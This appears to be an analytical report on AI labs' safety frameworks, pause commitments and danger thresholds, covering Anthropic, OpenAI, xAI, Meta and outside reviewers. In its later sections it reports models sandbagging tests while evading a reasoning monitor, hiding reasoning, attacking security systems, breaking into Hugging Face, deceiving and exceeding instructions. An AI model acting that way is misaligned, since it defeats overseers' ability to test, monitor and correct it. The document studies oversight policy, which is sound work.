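Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build such a model, and one rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful, so the appendix doesn't require it to delay. But a promise to stop would matter most in a close race against at least one careless company. Uncertainty also makes a required delay less likely, because Anthropic must first have clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack the information.

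Version 2.0 might have excused Anthropic in the same race, but only if the company publicly invoked the exception. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz says that the old exception applied only if a competitor had passed a threshold or was about to, but Anthropic may now pass one first.

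Anthropic made a small concession in version 3.1, on 2 April. Its page of policy updates (2026) explains that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Any company is free to stop making its own product, and the page adds that this was already true of version 3.0. By version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 8 July, Anthropic had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix did not cover. That wording indicates something about its intentions, but it didn't restore the duty to stop.

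### What replaced the promise

Anthropic divided its old commitments into things it would do whatever its rivals did and things it thought the whole industry should do. For AI that could help an expert team create a new biological weapon worse than Covid-19, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that attackers could not misuse or steal the model. This would probably require security good enough to resist most state hackers. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats.

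It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic calls these public goals and "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress. By April it had met two of them, which were to launch ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on how better data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is a fairly easy goal to meet, and Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

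The other addition was a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must estimate the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally, and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it wants to proceed partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The report then needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. In other cases, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Outside experts review some reports but cannot stop a release.

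These reports add information, especially about internal models, which outsiders otherwise learn little about. Williams and Freund noted that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But if Anthropic finds a serious danger, it can now publish the finding and carry on, whereas the old policy would have required it to stop or publicly invoke its exception. Williams and Freund doubted that a report of unacceptable risk would alarm the public or governments as much as a pause would.

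### Why Anthropic said it changed course

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests had turned out ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that when models reached dangerous levels, governments would see the evidence and require everyone to adopt safeguards. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need later might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

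Competition connected these reasons. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic also wrote in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen, so by its own account no pause was due. It withdrew the promise because it expected not to want to keep it.

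The timing allows a less generous interpretation. One old threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that level, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, though it would not automatically have stopped training.

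Anthropic's defenders can cite the same episode. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing those consequences might make its risk assessments more candid. The dates are consistent with both that explanation and the possibility that Anthropic moved a threshold as its models approached it.

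### The case that the change was honest

By early 2026, Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause when its safeguards fell behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. Williams and Freund preferred the third option. They reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

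A promise that a company does not intend to keep can do damage. Legislators may decide not to require a pause because the company has already promised one, and safety researchers may take jobs there for the same reason. Anthropic gave them a chance to adjust by withdrawing the promise before it had to act on it. It also kept its existing protections. Some of its harshest critics accepted part of this argument. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly rewriting the policy just before a release.

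Anthropic could have been honest about the promise and still replaced it with something stronger. Williams and Freund suggested that it could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or to getting board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would have forced it to fall behind competitors. They also argued that if the problem was collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

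### The case that it broke a promise

A promise to stop when safeguards fall behind is valuable mainly because it holds even when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it wrote an exception to its promise to account for them. It later widened the exception, then dropped the general rule because competitors might not follow it. By then it had already benefited from the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict laws.

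The dispute was most bitter over whether staff had presented the policy as binding. Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He also cited an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger had replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy showed where the lines were, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them.

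Hubinger's defence is consistent with the wording of that exchange, because the critic had asked about clarity. Habryka's private conversations are harder to check. But Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that much of the first policy's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 did. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. Thomas had no obvious reason to invent an admission that embarrassed him and his employer, so it is better evidence than the accusations.

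He made an exception for Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. Karnofsky had helped ARC Evals develop the idea in 2023, before joining Anthropic, and had written publicly about escape clauses. Thomas also disclosed that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of the change. Anthropic may not have settled on a new policy by then, but people outside the company still treated the old one as firm.

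The two cases are compatible, because one is mainly about how Anthropic behaved in 2026 and the other about what it had led people to believe before then. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy and followed its own procedure when it did, so it is hard to argue that it breached the document. But it had also used the word "commit" and hadn't corrected employees who described the policy as binding. Readers could reasonably have taken that as a promise, which Anthropic then withdrew.

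Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports and safety roadmaps, but he took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He worried that without a fixed point at which work must halt, there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta promised

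At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a pledge not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Their individual policies were more flexible than the pledge.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from developing one further if the risk remained above "high". The second version, dated 15 April 2025, still halts development at the "Critical" level until OpenAI has worked out suitable safeguards. But it added a provision allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully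 increase the overall danger. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions, and its leadership can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other measures such as more precise testing. Because it allowed alternatives to a pause, this promise was weaker than Anthropic's from the beginning. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. A year later, Anthropic built version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around much the same idea.

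Meta's earlier policy promised a halt at its critical threshold. Its new Advanced AI Scaling Framework, published on 7 April 2026, still has a critical level for models whose continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. But a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judged that Meta had backslid on its commitment to pause. The same reviewer thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and OpenAI had weakened its own by allowing for competitors' behaviour.

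Another reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The dates only partly support this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made allowances for less careful rivals by April 2025, so version 3.0 cannot have caused those changes. Meta's new framework appeared six weeks after version 3.0. Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse, but the timing alone doesn't show that Meta did.

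### How the July 2026 AI Safety Index graded the labs

The Future of Life Institute published these judgements as part of a broader assessment. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. One area, with four indicators, covered safety frameworks.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (4.3 is an A+) | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
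| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to stop unilaterally as they approached danger. It urged Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 and Google DeepMind to reverse its own retreat. Yet these four companies received the four highest grades for safety frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework, so they had much less to weaken. Companies earn credit for publishing a detailed policy, and a lab can score well even after removing its pledge to stop.

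Different reviewers might well have given higher grades, because the panel was not a neutral sample of opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute had long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members shared its concerns. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. The institute's web page for the Index quotes Krueger calling the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute also counted endorsement of its own 2025 statement on superintelligence as one of the 37 indicators.

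The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. It is strongest for Anthropic, which announced and explained the change. OpenAI's allowance for competitors is also public, but OpenAI still promises to halt at the "Critical" level, so it weakened its commitment without abolishing it. The judgement on Meta is the least secure of the four, because the institute attributes it to a single reviewer and Meta kept a critical level in its new framework.

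Mistral, which came last, objected that the Index penalised companies that publish their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers could build in the safety controls they needed, and that it was risky to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what was safe for everyone. The objection is fair for some of the grades, since an index built around a developer's own controls tends to favour companies that keep their weights private. It is a weaker answer on pausing, because although Mistral can decline to release its next model, it cannot recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

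## Has any lab set danger thresholds that it could not move?

A conditional pause depends on the danger threshold that triggers it. If a company can raise the threshold while its models approach it, the pause may never come. A strict threshold would have four properties:

- The company sets it before any model is close to it.
- Someone can measure whether a model has crossed it.
- Crossing it triggers a stated response.
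- The company cannot change the threshold or the response once a model gets close.

The last property is the hardest to achieve, because a company can amend any policy it wrote. To give up that freedom, it would have to sign a contract, accept a law or let an outside body control the amendments. No frontier lab has publicly done this for a danger threshold. But several have set thresholds with some of the other properties, and Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have each had a model that tested one.

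### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most labs use capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A risk threshold instead limits expected harm, which is the probability of an event in a given year multiplied by the damage it would do.

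Suppose a company estimates that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 50,000 people. The expected harm is five deaths a year. If the company's limit is one, it must either add safeguards that cut the probability to 1 in 50,000 or withhold the model. A single limit on expected deaths treats this risk as no worse than a 1 in 10 chance of 50 deaths, so some industries set much tighter limits on the worst accidents. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

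Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They considered risk thresholds more principled, because a company has to say how much harm it will accept, but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They recommended that companies first choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately decide how much risk was acceptable.

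### What outsiders asked for

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who signed a statement proposing five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
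- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines

In the Beijing statement, the scientists wanted governments to register large training runs and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. But they left the lines vague. They did not say how much of an increase was "substantial" or how large a loss was "serious", and they acknowledged that researchers still had to turn the red lines into tests.

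The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with working definitions and robust enforcement. It left governments to choose the lines. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. They signed as individuals and did not commit their employers. By early December 2026, governments had not announced an agreement.

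In late 2025 Russell asked AI companies to prove that they could keep the annual risk of losing control of their systems below one in a hundred million, which he compared to the standard for nuclear reactors. He complained that the companies' leaders instead talked about risks of one in ten or higher and could not justify those figures either. A company could easily write his limit into a policy, but it could not prove that it had met the limit, and nobody could show that it had broken it, because no existing method can distinguish a one in a hundred million chance from a one in a thousand chance. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable record for systems more capable than any yet built.

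### What companies accepted at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledge, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, two months after the Beijing statement. Each promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless it adequately reduced them, and to explain how it had chosen those thresholds. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below them. Under the pledge, it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold.

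The commitment was serious on paper because it included a threshold, a measurement and a response as severe as anything the Beijing scientists had asked for. But each company decided for itself what was intolerable. It was supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and nothing in the text stopped it from revising the thresholds later.

The Seoul commitments were weaker than the Beijing proposal in that they let companies set their own thresholds. This was arguably a reasonable way to start, because in 2024 companies knew more than governments about what their models could do, and no government had a list of thresholds ready to impose. Governments had a chance to replace the companies' thresholds with their own. At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit in February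 2025, but the Paris declaration contained none.

### What the published frameworks commit companies to do

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it measures them against its limits, what it does to reduce them, and who oversees its decisions.

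Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
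| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The governance gap is the most revealing, because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The second International AI Safety Report also noted that AI developers make little use of quantitative thresholds. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Several measured risk against what competitors were doing. Stelling and colleagues warned that this could let standards fall across the industry, since each company could point to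 the others.

They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them less specific between versions without clearly justifying the change. When a company publishes no log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. An explicit limit on risk would help, because anyone could see if the company raised it.

The percentages deserve some caution. SaferAI based its criteria on a framework that its researchers had helped write, and Siméon Campos worked on both. The team scored the companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it commits to. Low scores are also to be expected, because the field has had a couple of years to develop practices that took aviation decades. The finding about undefined risk tolerance depends least on the choice of criteria, because readers can check for themselves whether the policies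 set a limit.

### Anthropic changed its security standard eight days early

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which included a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Anthropic had narrowed that standard on 14 May, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It no longer had to protect against "sophisticated insiders", by which it meant people with access to the systems that process the weights.

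Anthropic regarded this as a minor change. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a small safety organisation, was not so sure. Anthropic hadn't said how many employees had this kind of access, and he thought it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also noted that criminal groups commonly break into a company by hacking an employee's account, so it is difficult to guard against outside criminals without also guarding against insiders. His main complaint was that lowering a requirement just before it applies defeats the purpose of setting it in advance.

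The new standard may have been more sensible. Engineers who run a model need some access to it, and stopping a determined engineer from abusing that access is very hard. But Anthropic knew this when it wrote the earlier version, and it could have corrected the standard months before it needed to comply.

In this case, Anthropic kept its capability threshold but changed what it had to do once a model crossed it, which can have much the same effect as moving the threshold. A company that promises strong safeguards has not fully kept its promise if it redefines "strong" just before a model needs them. Anthropic was more careful about the threshold itself. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, although it had not established that it was.

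### xAI released a model above its own limit

In August 2025 xAI published a risk management framework that set a numerical limit on a named public test, which is rare in the industry. The test, MASK, measures dishonesty. Researchers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, and count how often it contradicts its own beliefs. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% for deployment.

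Later that month xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, and reported in its model card a dishonesty rate of about 72%. The company said the score was not a serious concern because people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant.

xAI's reason has some merit, since MASK mostly tests what a model says in conversation, and a poor score may not predict how well it writes code. But coding agents also report on their own work, and one that falsely claims its program passed every test can do real damage. More importantly, xAI gave this reason after it had the score, when the framework could already have included a different limit for coding models if they needed one.

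The limit had three of the four properties of a strict threshold: xAI set it in advance, anyone with the model could measure it, and the framework tied it to deployment. It was also very lenient, since a model could lie under pressure almost half the time and still pass. xAI missed it within weeks and released the model anyway. Outsiders could see this because the limit was a precise number, and they could not have if xAI had promised only "acceptable" honesty.

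### What OpenAI did when a model reached "Critical"

OpenAI was the first to reach the top level of its own scale. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the framework's second version, described "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". A model reaches the higher one, "Critical", if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

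OpenAI's duty to "halt further development" at this level lasted only until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It could therefore lift the halt by writing that specification. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, noted that the company had not yet worked out the standard. A separate passage required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but there too OpenAI's leadership had the final say.

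In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for an upcoming model called Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August some Astra training and testing had met the new requirements and was continuing, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was also on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

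It is hard to tell how much of this slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It was also rebuilding its security partly because of the break-in. But the threshold clearly had some effect, because after 7 August OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including outside training and testing, and delayed parts of the model's development and release.

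Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If a reasonable suspicion was enough, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, but it stopped only part. If the duty began when the company confirmed the rating, it already had new controls by then and could argue that no halt was due. The wording slightly favours OpenAI, because it ties the halt to what a model can do and requires only extra safeguards for a model that is "forecasted" to reach Critical. But a rule for the most dangerous models should make clear when the duty to halt begins, because a company has the most reason to stop while it is still finding out how dangerous its model is.

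OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model got this far. On 18 August it was still promising an update. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI is not known to have published the new version before it released Astra. It applied the old test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without a published standard for what that meant at Critical.

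### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI based its case on improved protections. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. The company at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and it added monitors that could interrupt the model if it seemed to be acting without authorisation.

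OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that four private organisations looked for serious ways around the safeguards and reported none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new ones, which it then tried to fix. These protections are substantial, and most would also make the model safer to develop. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

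The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public received a summary of the internal report used for that decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported that the Financial Times had described the team behind these assessments as disbanded in July, while OpenAI insisted that it still existed.

OpenAI deserves credit for declaring that its model had reached the top level, which delayed a major product. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios. Of the three companies, OpenAI came closest to letting a danger threshold work as intended. But the "halt" was a partial pause of a few weeks, and OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, also decided when the pause could end.

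OpenAI's next decision was stricter and did not depend on the Critical threshold. In late September it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for alignment, in words quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that the model was more prone than earlier ones to deception and to exceeding its instructions. He praised the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI had used its discretion to be more cautious than its capability thresholds required, but it could also use that discretion to be less cautious.

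### Were the thresholds too ambiguous to keep?

The labs' main defence is that the tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic gave this defence when it dropped its promise to stop. The Astra results suggest that the problem is real.

One of OpenAI's biology tests measures practical laboratory knowledge and has a warning level of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. Counting each refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%, so whether Astra exceeded the warning level depended on how refusals were counted. OpenAI used the higher figure and, with scores on two other tests also above their warning levels, kept the safeguards for High.

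The cyber rating involved just as much judgement. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser to attack, and it produced a working exploit after 29 hours. They then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It also broke the security of an operating system within 12 hours. On one set of tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for Sol, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It is unclear whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" hardened systems. OpenAI could have used Irregular's result to argue for a lower rating, but chose the higher one.

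Tests may become even less conclusive as models learn to underperform on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this on its own, though it had no evidence that Astra would. Even a precisely worded threshold offers little protection if a model can avoid it by deliberately failing a test.

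Ambiguity is therefore a good reason to doubt a low score, but a much weaker reason to relax a safeguard. A company that cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold can assume that it has. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it for a few weeks with Astra. This approach will sometimes delay a harmless model, and such delays will become more common as more models land in the uncertain range. That may be a serious objection for a company that thinks its rivals will not wait, but the company should present it as an objection to the delays that caution causes.

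The defence also doesn't fit two of the three cases. Anthropic narrowed its security standard because of what the safeguards had to withstand, not because a test of the model's abilities was unclear. xAI's number and result were both clear.

Labs do need some freedom to change their tests, because models eventually get nearly everything right on an old test or recall the answers from their training data, and the test stops being useful. A lab can replace a test without making it easier for its model to pass. OpenAI retired two biology tests for the Critical level during its work on Astra but still published the model's results on them. Astra scored 0% on one, where the old warning level was 30%, and about 11% on the other, where it was 90%, so dropping the tests did not help the model pass. OpenAI chose the warning levels for three replacement tests after internal discussions and a survey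 of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them again.

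## Has any lab let outsiders block a release?

When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" and released it two days later, it had set the threshold, judged the safeguards and ended the pause itself. Outsiders have proposed several ways to hand part of that decision to somebody else. No frontier lab is known to have given a private organisation the power to stop a release, but labs have granted weaker powers, and they granted more of them in late 2026. An outsider might be able to do any of five things:

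1. Test: run experiments on a model, ideally before its release.
2. See internal evidence: read training records, internal test results and monitoring logs, or question the staff.
3. Publish: tell the public what they found, even if the company dislikes it.
4. Require an answer: oblige the company to fix a problem or explain why it won't.
5. Block: stop a model's release or use.

The list runs roughly from the least to the most burdensome power for a lab to grant, but outsiders can have one without another. Anyone with an ordinary account can test a chatbot and publish the results without seeing anything internal, and a government can ban a model it has never tested.

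### What outsiders proposed, and what they got

Almost everyone in GovAI's 2023 survey wanted outside audits before deployment, but the statement they endorsed didn't cover what should happen if a model failed one. By contrast, the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed could have enforced a pause.

The labs accepted outside testing but did not agree to be bound by the results. OpenAI, for instance, has described outside assessments as additional evidence alongside its own, "helping to inform responsible deployment decisions". Compared with a proposal like Alaga and Schuett's, this is a diluted audit, because the lab can still release a model over an assessor's objections.

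PauseAI wanted an international agency to approve models before deployment. Without waiting for a treaty, a lab could adopt the core of this proposal by promising not to release a model until a named outside body had approved it. No lab is known to have made that promise, so the labs appear to have declined the idea.

A third proposal asked for much less and would have helped far more people. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 100 researchers and others signed an accompanying open letter. The problem they described was that testing a model's safeguards usually means trying to defeat them, which looks like misuse and often breaks the company's terms of service. A researcher who did it could lose their account or, in principle, face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues asked companies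 for two protections:

- A legal safe harbour: the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith safety research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws.
- A technical safe harbour: the company promises not to suspend accounts for such research. It could let a trusted third party, such as a university, decide who qualifies, or offer researchers a proper appeal.

They wanted independent people to be able to test and publish without the company choosing them first. They thought company-run access programmes were a poor substitute because the company picks the participants. They did not ask to see training data or to delay a release. OpenAI extended an existing legal safe harbour for security researchers to some research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety work. No leading lab is known to have adopted the technical protection in full.

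| Proposal | Powers sought | Response from the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual auditor (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) | Test, see internal evidence, block | Diluted: testing as advice |
| Approval before deployment (PauseAI, 2024) | Block | Declined |
| Safe harbour (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) | Test and publish | Diluted: some legal protection |

The labs later did nearly the opposite of what the safe harbour campaign had proposed. They chose a handful of organisations and gave them much deeper access than Longpre and colleagues had wanted for everyone.

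### What happens after a bad review at Anthropic

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of some Risk Reports, but only once models are capable enough. Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require review, but it began pilot reviews anyway.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers. It says they should know AI safety research well, have incentives to be candid and have no major conflicts of interest, and it promises them a version of the report with few or no redactions. They can see internal evidence and publish their judgement of it, but they can't block a release.

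METR has done several of these reviews, and the one it published in May 2026 gives some idea of what they can change. It covered the part of the February Risk Report on whether models such as Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) published its original review with an updated one that accounted for expected changes to the report. It explained how the two differed and promised another if Anthropic's final text materially affected its opinion.

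METR expected changes to the report rather than the release. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February, about three months before the review became public, so even a very negative review would have come too late to affect the launch.

In the next round, METR and Anthropic disagreed about a danger threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". An outside body with power over the threshold could have treated that doubt as a crossing, but METR could only record its opinion, nearly four months after 15 July.

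### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the labs

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its launch, after the company had made most of its decisions about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that testing this late can't work for the most serious risks.

Part of the argument is that companies use their models internally long before they sell them, and a model with bad aims could do damage in that period, for example by running copies of itself without permission or corrupting the training of its successor. The behaviour behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose well before the final checkpoint, the finished version that testers usually get, so no test of that version could have prevented it.

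Apollo also pointed out that safety depends on the company as well as the model. A tester with access only to the model can't find out whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Behaviour recorded during training or ordinary work is harder for a model to stage.

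Apollo concluded that evaluators needed "employee-equivalent access". This would greatly expand outsiders' ability to run tests and see internal evidence, but would not by itself let them publish their findings or block a release.

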